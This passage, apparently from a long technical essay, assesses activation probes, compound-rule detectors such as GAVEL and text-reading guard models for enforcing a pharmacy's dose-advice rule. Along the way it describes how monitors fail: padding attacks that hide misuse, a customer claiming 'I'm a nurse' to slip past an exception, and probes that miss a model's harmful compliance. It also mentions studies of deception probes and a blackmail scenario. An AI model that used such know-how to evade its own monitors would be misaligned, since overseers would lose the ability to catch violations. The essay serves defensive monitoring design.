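$$\text{recommend a dose} \land \text{medicines} \land \lnot\,\text{verified clinician}$$

where $\lnot$ means "not". None of the 23 elements covers any of these three parts, so the pharmacy would have to create them all. GAVEL's syntax allows "not", but none of the nine rules in its main test uses it.

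For rules joined by "and", GAVEL can also give a score that the pharmacy can raise or lower a threshold on. It is the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities:

$$S = \Big(\prod_{c=1}^{k} p[c]\Big)^{1/k}$$

If three elements have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the score is 0.34, whereas their ordinary average is 0.62. One missing element therefore lowers the score a lot, as it should in an "and" rule.

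### Tests on nine kinds of misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested rules for nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and three kinds of scam. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations showing the misuse and 500 permitted ones on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. To set the thresholds, the researchers used 50 of the 150 misuse conversations and another 20 checked conversations per element. These are averages over the nine categories, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model:

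| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positives on related permitted conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.4% |
| Activation classifier trained on whole categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, a text classifier | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| CAST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |

Judging by its figures, GAVEL caught about 93% of the misuse. At the same rates, the pharmacy would catch about 46 of its 50 daily violations and get about 40 false alarms, which its staff could easily handle. The category classifier's false positives were concentrated in a few categories. It flagged 35% of the permitted conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged none of them.

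The CAST result provides little evidence about compound rules, because the researchers ran only CAST's first step, which compares a projection with a threshold, and did not combine conditions. They may also have omitted the search over both directions of comparison in Lee and colleagues' own procedure. On tax scams, CAST's AUROC was 0.08, so it ranked nearly every case backwards. Reversing the comparison would give 0.92. Choosing the better direction in each category would have given an average of about 0.82.

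GAVEL did worse on conversations that its creators had not generated. It flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary requests to an assistant, while the category classifier flagged 3%. At the pharmacy, 8.8% would mean about 880 false alarms a day. This figure presumably counts alarms from any of the nine rules, and nine independent rules that each flagged 1% would together flag 8.6%. A company that enforces many rules therefore needs each rule's false-alarm rate to be much lower than the overall rate it can tolerate. On DialogueSum, a set of everyday conversations, GAVEL flagged only 0.8%.

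A language model reading the text did about as well as GAVEL on the main categories. Given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, GPT-4 caught 94% of violations on average, the same as GAVEL in that comparison, but it flagged 5.7% of permitted conversations, compared with GAVEL's 1%. Without the definitions, GPT-4 caught 92% and flagged only 0.1%. Most of the extra false alarms came from the election rule, "create content and electoral politics", which literally covers a neutral guide to a ballot. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the permitted conversations in this category with the definitions and none without them. GAVEL flagged 1%, possibly because its detectors had learned something narrower than the names of the rule's elements suggest.

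When an attacker hid misuse in large amounts of harmless text, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one might do better. GAVEL also did better on a subtler test, in which an assistant covertly promoted a medical service while claiming to give neutral advice. It caught 73% of 250 such conversations and flagged one of 100 permitted ones, whereas GPT-4 caught 24% and flagged none. This test is the closest to the pharmacy's business, but with only 100 permitted conversations, the true false-positive rate could be several per cent.

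### New combinations and new elements

GAVEL needs training examples for new elements but not for new combinations of existing ones. If the pharmacy already had detectors for "recommend a dose" and "medicines", and then added one for "user is under 16" to enforce a different policy, it could forbid dose advice to children by writing one formula. As elements are added, the number of possible rules grows much faster than the amount of training data needed. Twenty-three elements need 6,900 training texts and allow 253 rules that combine two elements, plus longer ones.

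To add an element, the pharmacy would have to generate examples of it and probably retrain the network that all the elements share. It might then need to check the old elements' thresholds. The medical-marketing rule combined "build trust", one of the 23 elements, with four new ones such as "healthcare" and "promoting".

The nine-category test mostly measures how well elements work on the problems they were designed for. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from a specific violation, defining elements that capture it, and then writing the rule. Seven of their nine rules contain at least one element that appears in no other rule, so only the rules for phishing and e-commerce scams could have been written entirely from elements in the other rules. Those two had balanced accuracies of 0.97 and 0.95 in the main test, which suggests that reuse can work, but the data used to set thresholds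 included misuse from both categories. The e-commerce rule's false-positive rate also varied, from 0% in the main test to 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the experiment on which activations to read. A stricter test would build elements and set thresholds for eight categories, then write a rule for the ninth from those elements alone.

GAVEL can also automate this process. Given a description of a violation, language-model agents write the rule, identify which elements are missing and generate training texts for them. Another model then checks the results. On samples from outside benchmarks, the resulting detectors caught 76% of requests for phishing guidance, 97% of politically risky content, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech. These detectors are zero-shot, like a probe trained on synthetic examples. *GAVEL* gives no false-positive rates for these benchmarks, so the detectors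 may also flag a lot of harmless text.

### How errors combine

Suppose a rule requires three elements, and each detector finds its element 90% of the time when it is present and reports it 10% of the time when it is absent. If the errors are independent, the rule catches

$$0.9^3 = 72.9\%$$

of violations and falsely flags

$$0.1^3 = 0.1\%$$

of conversations that contain none of the elements. Joining the same detectors with "or" does the reverse. It catches 99.9% of conversations that contain all three elements and flags 27.1% of those that contain none.

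The 0.1% makes an "and" rule look better than it is, because a permitted conversation often contains some of the elements:

| Elements really present | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% |
| Two | 8.1% |
| One | 0.9% |
| None | 0.1% |

Nearly every conversation at the pharmacy is about medicines, so one of the rule's three elements is almost always present. If every permitted conversation contained two of the three, the pharmacy would get about 800 false alarms a day instead of ten. To catch 90% of violations, each detector would need to find its element 96.5% of the time.

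Detectors that tend to make the same mistakes change these figures. If two detectors each report an element with probability $q$, and the correlation between their reports is $\rho$, the probability that both report is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

With $q$ = 10%, both detectors are wrong in 1% of harmless conversations if their errors are uncorrelated, and in 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The same correlation raises the share of violations that both catch from 81% to 85.5%, because they also miss the same cases more often. At a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing. GAVEL's detectors share a network, the monitored model's activations and a generator for their training texts, so their errors seem likely to be somewhat correlated. For instance, a long explanation of tablet strengths could set off both "medicines" and "recommend a dose".

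Like a max-pooled probe, GAVEL is more prone to false alarms in long conversations. It continues to count an element as present after detecting it. This probably explains why padding did not hide misuse from it, but it also means that false detections persist. Suppose a detector wrongly reports its element in 0.1% of five-token segments, independently each time. Over 1,000 tokens, it makes at least one false detection in 18% of harmless conversations, and three independent detectors all do so in 0.6%. Over 10,000 tokens, these figures rise to 86% and 65%. A shorter window would reduce false alarms, but it could miss violations whose parts are far apart.

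### Exceptions

The word "not" swaps the effects of a detector's errors. If the clinician detector misses a verified clinician, the pharmacy gets a false alarm, and if it reports one who isn't there, the pharmacy misses a violation. With independent errors, the two rates are

$$\text{violations caught} = r_d\,(1-f_v) \qquad \text{excepted cases flagged} = r_d\,(1-r_v)$$

where $r_d$ is the share of dose recommendations that the first detector finds, $r_v$ is the share of clinicians that the second finds, and $f_v$ is its false-positive rate. With the same 90% and 10% as before, the rule catches 81% of violations and flags 9% of the doses given to clinicians. If the pharmacy gives 1,000 such doses a day, that is 90 false alarms.

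The rule could do much worse than these averages in the cases that matter most. The unverified customer who writes "I'm a nurse" could easily set off a clinician detector. If that happened 80% of the time, the rule would catch only 18% of violations by such customers. The database lookup suggested earlier avoids both problems and fits easily into a Boolean rule, because a 1 can come from the pharmacy's records as well as from a detector.

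When a rule contains only "and" and "or" and covers the whole conversation, an alarm never needs to be withdrawn, because elements can only be added. A rule with "not" can be true at first and false later, for example if the assistant recommends a dose at token 500 and the user's status appears at token 600. The pharmacy would have to decide whether to act at once or wait, and if it waited, the customer would already have seen the dose.

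CAST implements "not" by reversing the comparison with the threshold, which selects every prompt the original condition excludes. Lee and colleagues used this to confine a model to one subject, and the model then also refused categories they had not trained on, such as gambling and malware. This worked better for subjects that differed more in meaning from the rest, so confining a model to hate speech was easier than confining it to legal opinions. That is discouraging for a clinician detector, because nurses and patients ask about the same medicines in similar words. Lee and colleagues also found that rules that remove refusals under one condition can weaken rules that add them under another. The pharmacy could avoid that conflict by evaluating the whole formula before steering the model.

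### Which act, and whose

A compound rule can give the wrong verdict even when its element detectors are perfect. A customer might write, "My sister is a nurse. How much metformin should I take?" If the assistant recommends a dose, the conversation contains both a clinician and a dose recommendation, but the clinician is not the person asking. An assistant could also explain what metformin does and then recommend an amount of plant food. The elements "medicines" and "recommend an amount" would both be present, but the amount would not be for the medicine. GAVEL's list records which elements have appeared, but not what they apply to. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes? (2026)* makes a similar distinction by training some probes to predict whether a text mentions an object and others to predict which box the object is in.

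Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to recover these connections from activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method should conclude that Greg is the nurse. One set of probes finds the names, jobs, foods and countries in a text. A second step measures how strongly the model connects any two of them:

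$$d(h_s, h_t) = h_s^\top U S^2 U^\top h_t$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the activations at two tokens, the columns of $U$ are directions that carry information about which things belong together, and $S$ weights those directions. The method assigns each job to the name with the highest $d$. The researchers found the directions by erasing the information that linked names to attributes, then looking for small changes to the activations that restored the model's correct answers.

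The test used short texts about two people, with six facts per text. On simple template sentences, the method got all six facts right 97% of the time. With random directions in place of $U$, it never got all six right, although the probes for names, jobs, foods and countries were each still at least 99% accurate. So a system can detect every element almost perfectly and still get no text completely right about who did what.

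The full method is not ready for use in the pharmacy. On texts rewritten as short stories, it got all six facts right only 55% of the time, and Feng and colleagues consider it too noisy for texts about more than two people. It also chooses from fixed lists of names and attributes, whereas customers can mention anyone.

A compound rule could at least state the connections it needs. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment (2026)*, which checks images against safety rules, turns each rule into a tree that uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements about one object's state or a relation between two objects. The pharmacy's version would be "the assistant recommends a dose of a medicine *to this user*, and *this user* is not a verified clinician". This is more precise than three separate flags, but the pharmacy would need detectors for relations, which are harder to build.

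### One description for the whole rule

The alternative is to give one detector the complete rule, such as "recommends a dose of a medicine to someone who is not a verified clinician". This keeps the connections between the parts and needs only one threshold. Shi and colleagues combined requirements in UniSteer's descriptions partly because separately learned directions can interfere with each other.

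GAVEL outperformed the category classifier, which learned each kind of misuse as a whole. This is the closest we have to a direct comparison, but the classifier trained on 1,000 misuse conversations per category and no permitted ones. Training it on permitted conversations that resemble misuse might have removed many of its false alarms, so the result doesn't show that separate detectors are better than a well-trained joint one.

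A joint description also works only if the detector applies every part of it. Sadhu and colleagues tested a guard model that reads a written rule and points to the clause that governs the case. It identified the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with one that permitted the same conduct. With separate detectors, changing "and" to "and not" always changes how the code combines their outputs, and staff can see which part of the rule caused an alarm.

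For the pharmacy, combining a detector with a lookup seems best. "Recommends a dose of a medicine" describes a single act, so one detector should learn it as a whole, from examples that include plant food and explanations of metformin, while the lookup handles the exception. If the detector finds 90% of dose recommendations and the records are correct, the rule catches 90% of violations and flags no verified clinicians. Any remaining false alarms would come from permitted conversations that the detector mistakes for dose recommendations.

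## Telling a forbidden act from permitted work on the same topic

The pharmacy's dose detector has to work on conversations that are nearly all about medicines. If it has mostly learned to recognize the topic, it will flag explanations of metformin along with dose recommendations. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz measured how serious this problem can be by testing probes that separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on pairs of requests that share a topic.

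### A broad probe on matched pairs

For each of five language models, Schwarz computed a difference-of-means direction from a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores for other harmful requests, so it should catch about 95% of them.

Language models then drafted 450 pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed every one by hand. In each pair, one request asks for something harmful and the other asks for legitimate work on the same concrete topic, such as analysis, moderation or prevention. For instance, one might ask for a phishing email and the other for help labelling phishing emails to train a spam filter. These are the results on the main set of 70 pairs, with the directions and thresholds unchanged:

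| Model | AUROC on broad requests | AUROC on matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% |

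A monitor that behaved like this at the pharmacy would flag 6,800 to 9,800 of the 9,950 permitted conversations each day. The other three sets of pairs gave similar results, with 47% to 100% of harmless partners flagged.

### Why no threshold works

The results look much better in the fourth column of the table, which gives the share of pairs in which the harmful request outscored its own partner. Even the worst probe got 83% of pairs right, so the probes do respond to the difference between the harmful act and the legitimate work. But they also respond to the topic, which differs from pair to pair.

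Suppose that at the pharmacy, a dose recommendation for morphine scores 6 and an explanation of morphine scores 5, while for vitamin D the scores are 3 and 2. The monitor correctly scores the violation higher than the permitted explanation in each pair. But no single threshold gets all four right, because the morphine explanation scores higher than the vitamin D violation. A threshold of 2.5 flags the morphine explanation, and a threshold of 5.5 misses the vitamin D violation.

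One can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from topic. Suppose the two members of a pair share a topic score $t$, the harmful act adds a fixed amount $\delta$, and each request also has its own random error $\varepsilon$:

$$s_{\text{harmful}} = t + \delta + \varepsilon_1 \qquad s_{\text{harmless}} = t + \varepsilon_2$$

Within a pair, $t$ cancels. Between pairs it doesn't. If everything is normally distributed, then

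$$\Pr(\text{pair ranked correctly}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}\right) \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the topic scores and the errors. Schwarz's figures then imply that topic accounts for about 69% of the variance within each class for Llama 3.1 8B and about 46% for Qwen 2.5 32B. These are rough estimates, since 70 pairs don't pin down the ranking very precisely, but topic clearly matters a lot.

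Schwarz also randomly re-paired harmful requests with harmless ones from the same broad category. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 83% with the original partners to 71%. So the offset depends on the specific topic, and the pharmacy couldn't remove it just by setting one threshold for painkillers and another for vitamins.

Choosing a new threshold from matched pairs helped, but the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate on held-out pairs was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as assumed earlier, a monitor with these AUROCs would catch three to eleven of the pharmacy's 50 daily violations at a 1% false-positive rate.

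### Other classifiers and other training data

A difference of means is a crude way to fit a probe, so Schwarz tried three better methods on the same broad data: logistic regression, a support-vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. These probes made the opposite error, catching only 20% to 67% of harmful requests while flagging at most 21% of harmless partners. The probe that caught the highest share, 67%, flagged 7% of harmless partners. At those rates, the pharmacy would catch about 34 violations a day and get about 700 false alarms.

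Two classifiers that count words or short strings of characters did worse still on the matched pairs, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567, barely above chance. They had scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad requests, which shows how easy that test is. The activation probes stayed well above chance on the matched pairs, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary.

The results changed when Schwarz trained probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest. For the three models he tested, the AUROCs were between 0.980 and 0.995. Probes trained on the main set had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on the two largest other sets. Under the same assumption as before, a probe with an AUROC of 0.980 would catch 36 of the pharmacy's 50 violations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.995 would catch 45.

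So the models' activations did contain the information needed to separate harmful requests from their partners, but the broad direction missed most of it. Any method that relies on a general idea of harm or non-compliance to cover a new rule could have the same problem. Its direction may miss the relevant distinction even with a high AUROC on broad data, and a poor result doesn't show that the model fails to represent that distinction.

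Matched pairs may not be the only way to find a better direction. Schwarz also fitted probes on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories, 24 harmful and 19 harmless, without using any of the matched pairs. One method computes the direction as

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the two classes, after reducing the activations to at most 150 components. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which requests of the same class already vary a lot, and topic is one of these if each class covers many topics. With the off-topic contrast of (3, 2) from the earlier two-axis example, a within-class variance of 9 along the medicine axis and 1 along the amount axis would turn the direction to (0.33, 2), which mostly measures the recommending of amounts.

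This method ranked every pair in the main set correctly, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. At thresholds from the broad data, it caught 94% to 97% of harmful requests and flagged 16% to 26% of their partners. That false alarm rate is much lower than the earlier 69% to 99%, but the pharmacy would still get at least 1,500 false alarms a day. Schwarz picked the method for this threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so the figures may be optimistic. He also changed the reference data, the prompt format and the pooling, so we can't attribute the improvement to the covariance alone.

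Differences in wording could also explain the recovery with matched labels. When Schwarz trained the word-counting classifiers on matched pairs, they reached AUROCs of about 0.955, and adding activations to a text-based classifier gave no measurable improvement. The two kinds of request evidently differ in wording, perhaps because requests for analysis or prevention use different verbs. The matched probes may also have partly learned the habits of the language models that drafted the pairs. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels, but it judged the two requests in a pair to have the same framing only 72% of the time.

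There are other reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. The study covers five models, two of them modified to weaken their refusals, and its main results come from one kind of probe. Three of the five models met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for a clear failure, and the other two gave mixed results. The pairs are also single English requests, while the pharmacy's rule is mostly about the assistant's replies. Still, the false-positive rates are so high that the basic finding would hold even if the numbers were far off.

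### Alarming words and alarming topics

Researchers usually test for false alarms with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, the best-known set, has 250 safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and 200 unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?" Schwarz's broad probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts, at the same thresholds at which they flagged most of the matched partners. The Python question shares a verb with the question about killing a person, but it is on a different topic. If a pharmacy tested its monitor only on harmless uses of words like "dose", it could find a similarly low false-alarm rate, and the monitor could then flag most of the pharmacy's traffic.

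Some probes fail even this easier test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on public sets of malicious and ordinary requests flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. They also rewrote malicious requests to be harmless while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them correctly, so the probes had relied heavily on sentence structure. Schwarz used different layers, training data and thresholds from Wang and colleagues, and results on the same test ranged from 1.2% to 80%, which shows how much these choices matter.

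Probes do better on XSTest when they are trained on safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest itself and tested each one on word groups left out of its training. Across four models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the words or characters. This is good evidence that activations carry information about harm that word counts miss.

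Much of the probes' advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but that automated moderation judged safe, plus others it judged toxic. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the safe prompts and 59% to 81% of the toxic ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the problem. Some of the safe prompts may be mislabeled, but that probably doesn't explain why the probes flagged about a third of them.

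Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The XSTest contrast removed alarming words as a shortcut but left other shortcuts in place. This suggests that the pharmacy should vary more than one thing in its permitted examples. Some should explain a dose range, others read back the customer's own prescription (if the rule permits that), and others discuss an overdose in the news.

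### The request, the reply and the next action

A monitor can also respond to the situation the assistant is in rather than to what the assistant does. When a customer asks how much metformin to start on, a violation is likely. But if the assistant explains the medicine and refers the customer to a doctor, it hasn't broken the rule.

The position at which a probe reads a model's activations makes a large difference. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests on eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, fine-tuning on harmless data had made the model noticeably more likely to comply with harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version,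 including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The probe's score at that token reflected whether the request was harmful and was almost no help in predicting what the model would do.

Chat models insert a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply. At the last of these tokens, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The requests that a model complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side. A monitor that reads this last token may therefore miss exactly the cases where the assistant is about to break the rule, while one that reads the end of the request will flag customers whose questions the assistant handles properly. Cao and colleagues used ordinary instructions as their harmless requests, so their near-perfect AUROCs don't measure how well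 a monitor separates harmful from harmless requests on the same topic.

Predicting the action itself is harder. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) reports three failed attempts to detect misbehaviour before it happens. One activation direction separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its original with an AUROC of 1.000, but it never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action that the researchers had started for it.

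Probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified a prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another did no better than that guess in five of six combinations. Another attempt used directions for emotions in a blackmail scenario. When two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged.

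That last result must hold for any model that processes text from left to right. A monitor can't detect a decision before anything in the computation reflects it. Chat models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same state before the reply can lead to a dose recommendation in one run and a referral in another. The pharmacy should therefore monitor the reply as the assistant writes it. If even a brief violation is unacceptable, it should also hold back each sentence until the monitor has scored it.

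A probe that reads the reply may still not detect the act. Schwarz tried a simple score based on the first twenty or so tokens each model generated. It caught 90% to 99% of harmful requests in the main set, but also flagged 46% to 74% of the harmless partners and 63% to 70% of XSTest's safe prompts. Similarly, *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that deception probes often flag a model that is being openly sarcastic, rehearsing an actor's line or translating someone else's lie. An assistant that translates "take one tablet twice a day" from a customer's Polish prescription could set off the pharmacy's monitor in the same way.

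More precise labels seem to help. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent probe on over a million labelled pieces of conversations between users and AI agents. Each piece is one request, action or explanation, and a language model labelled it by working through a fixed series of questions about the company's cybersecurity policy. A harmful request and its refusal get different labels, so the probe has to learn that the refusal is harmless even though the topic is the same. The training data also included both harmful and harmless examples of network scanning, which can be either depending on its purpose.

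The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces at a threshold that Alfano and colleagues chose to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations. This is the best result here on a policy with fine distinctions, although a 5% rate would give the pharmacy about 500 false alarms a day. The labelling model left a piece unlabelled when its answers led to different verdicts, so the test omits the most ambiguous cases. The probe also learned only one policy, from far more data than the pharmacy would want to generate each time it changes a sentence of its policy.

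### Three causes of failure

When a monitor flags permitted work or misses a violation, the pharmacy needs to know why, because the remedies are quite different.

| Cause | Example at the pharmacy | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training contrast was wrong | The monitor flags an explanation of metformin | A probe trained on matched pairs gets it right | Matched pairs written from the rule |
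| The activations lack the information | The monitor can't tell whether a schedule exceeds a daily limit | Matched training fails, but a model that reasons first succeeds | Reasoning before the verdict, or ordinary code |
| The input lacks a fact | A clinician and a patient send identical messages | Identical text requires different verdicts | A lookup in the pharmacy's records |

Training the probe on the wrong contrast is the most likely cause of false alarms on explanations of medicines, and the easiest to fix. A language model can write pairs of violations and matching near-misses from the rule, as one did for GAVEL's tests. The pairs should cover morphine as well as vitamin D, so that the probe can't rely on how dangerous a medicine sounds. Schwarz's probes were trained on only 56 pairs at a time, but the pharmacy's cases may be more varied, so it may need more. The pharmacy should also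 test the probe on real conversations to check that it hasn't learned the language model's writing style.

The problem is harder when the activations lack the information the monitor needs. Suppose the pharmacy changed its rule to allow advice on paracetamol up to 4,000 mg a day. "Take two 500 mg tablets every four hours" comes to 6,000 mg a day, but the monitor can detect the violation only if the assistant has calculated the total and compared it with the limit, and it may have done neither. If it hasn't, better training pairs won't help.

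The benchmark by Sadhu and colleagues that crosses rules with scenarios seems to be a case of this kind, since even probes trained on it did poorly. A language model scored an AUROC of 0.507, no better than chance, when it had to give its verdict in a single token, but 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. Some of the information may still have been present in the single pass, and a different probe or layer might have found it.

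The remedy is to have a model do the reasoning first. A probe could then read the activations at the end of the reasoning, but by that point the model can simply write out its answer, and the monitor no longer saves much compute. For a numerical limit, it would be simpler to extract the amount and the interval from the reply and multiply them with ordinary code. The pharmacy's actual rule probably needs none of this, because the model is likely to track whether it is recommending a dose in order to write the sentence.

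Training and reasoning cannot supply a fact that is missing from the input. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail that compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved and flags replies that copy too much. In some tasks, the user had explicitly asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template. The guardrail flagged all 123 replies that fully did so, because it never received the user's request permitting the copying.

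For the clinician exception, a line in the system prompt giving the customer's verified status supplies the missing fact, but the monitor's score may not depend on that line. If the line never varied in the probe's training examples, the probe was not trained to use it, and the problem is now a wrong contrast instead of a missing fact. To check, the pharmacy can take a hundred conversations that contain doses, switch the status from "yes" to "no" and score them again. If the scores hardly change, the pharmacy needs training pairs that differ only in that line, or it can leave the exception to the database lookup.

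The lookup is safer because a customer can't talk their way past it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in security work, where an incident responder and an attacker can submit the same malicious code. It treats a stated role as useful for sorting requests but not as proof, and recommends expiring credentials that someone else issues and can revoke. For the pharmacy, a nurse whose registration has lapsed should therefore lose the exception automatically.

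A lookup works here because the rule depends on something the pharmacy records. If the exception were instead "unless the user needs the information for legitimate professional reasons", the pharmacy would have nothing to look up. Human reviewers struggle with such cases too. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) had three cybersecurity experts review 300 candidate requests and kept only those on which all three agreed, partly because the right classification often depended on authorisation that the request left unclear. The pharmacy can avoid much of this trouble by writing the rule so that every exception depends on a fact it can check.

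## Comparison with classifiers that read the text

Instead of monitoring activations, the pharmacy could send each conversation and the dose rule to a second model and ask whether the assistant broke the rule. If the rule changed, the pharmacy would only have to edit the text it sends. An activation monitor is worth building only if it catches more violations than the second model does, or about as many for much less money.

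### Where the rule is stored

A fixed-category classifier stores its rules in its weights. Meta's Llama Guard learned a standard list of harms from labelled examples, and dose advice to unverified customers isn't on it. To add it, the pharmacy would have to generate examples and retrain the classifier, much as it would with a probe. Putting the rule in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 13 for Llama Guard 3 on DynaBench, where flagging every dialogue would score about 66.

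A general language model can instead read the rule from its prompt, without training on rules of that kind. In the same tests, GPT-5.2 scored 77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the models that *SafePyramid* (2026) tested in June still had trouble applying a long policy. That benchmark starts with rules that a model can judge independently, then adds exceptions and conditions, like the pharmacy's "unless the user is a verified clinician", and finally uses unfamiliar policy frameworks. Nearly every model did worse at each step. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 54.2% on the benchmark's main measure.

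A policy-following guard model also reads the rule from its prompt, but its developers have trained it on many policies, so it can be much smaller. These models have particular trouble applying a whole policy at once. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open guard model from OpenAI, scored 23.6% on *SafePyramid* when it judged full policies and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. A pharmacy with ten rules might therefore get better results from ten calls, one per rule, but it would have to pay for each call.

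### DynaGuard and how closely it reads the rules

The DynaGuard models are fine-tuned versions of the Qwen3 chat models that can give a verdict immediately or write out their reasoning first. *DynaGuard* reports that the largest version had the best average score across DynaBench and several ordinary safety benchmarks, and that it beat GPT-4o-mini even without reasoning. Training on DynaBench's varied policies accounted for part of the gain, and training the models to reason added more.

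In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether such models apply the rules they receive. They took cases that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary chat model half its size, switched in 64%, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons first switched in 82%. Some of the remaining rules may have overlapped with the deleted one, but that would have affected all three models.

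Reordering the rules shouldn't matter either, but it lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Deleting the whole policy lowered the model's F1 from 57 to below 6. Apparently, DynaGuard-8B needs a policy in its input to flag much, but what it flags depends only loosely on what the policy forbids. A guard model like this might keep flagging dose advice after the pharmacy withdrew the rule against it.

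### Ten latent tokens

Reasoning helps a model stick to the rules, but it is slow. LPG, short for Latent Policy Guardrail, is an attempt by Li and colleagues to get the benefit of reasoning without the wait. They first trained a teacher model to write out the user's intent, then the relevant rules, then a verdict with the numbers of any broken rules. The student model, which has four billion parameters, replaces the first two parts with ten "latent tokens", four for the intent and six for the rules. At a latent token, the model doesn't choose a word. It transforms its last-layer activation and uses the result as the next input:

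$$e_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(h_t^{(L)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the activation at position $t$ after the last layer, $\text{Proj}$ is a small learned function, and $e_{t+1}$ is the input at the next position. The student then outputs only a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, the student also learns to match the teacher's activations at the point where the verdict begins. Without this matching, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

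The researchers tested LPG on GuardSet-X, another collection of cases with written policies, and on a harder version of DynaBench with shuffled rules and some of the broken rules deleted:

| Guard | Accuracy on GuardSet-X | Accuracy on harder DynaBench | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 s |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.38 s |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 0.23 s |
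| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.30 s |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.75 s |

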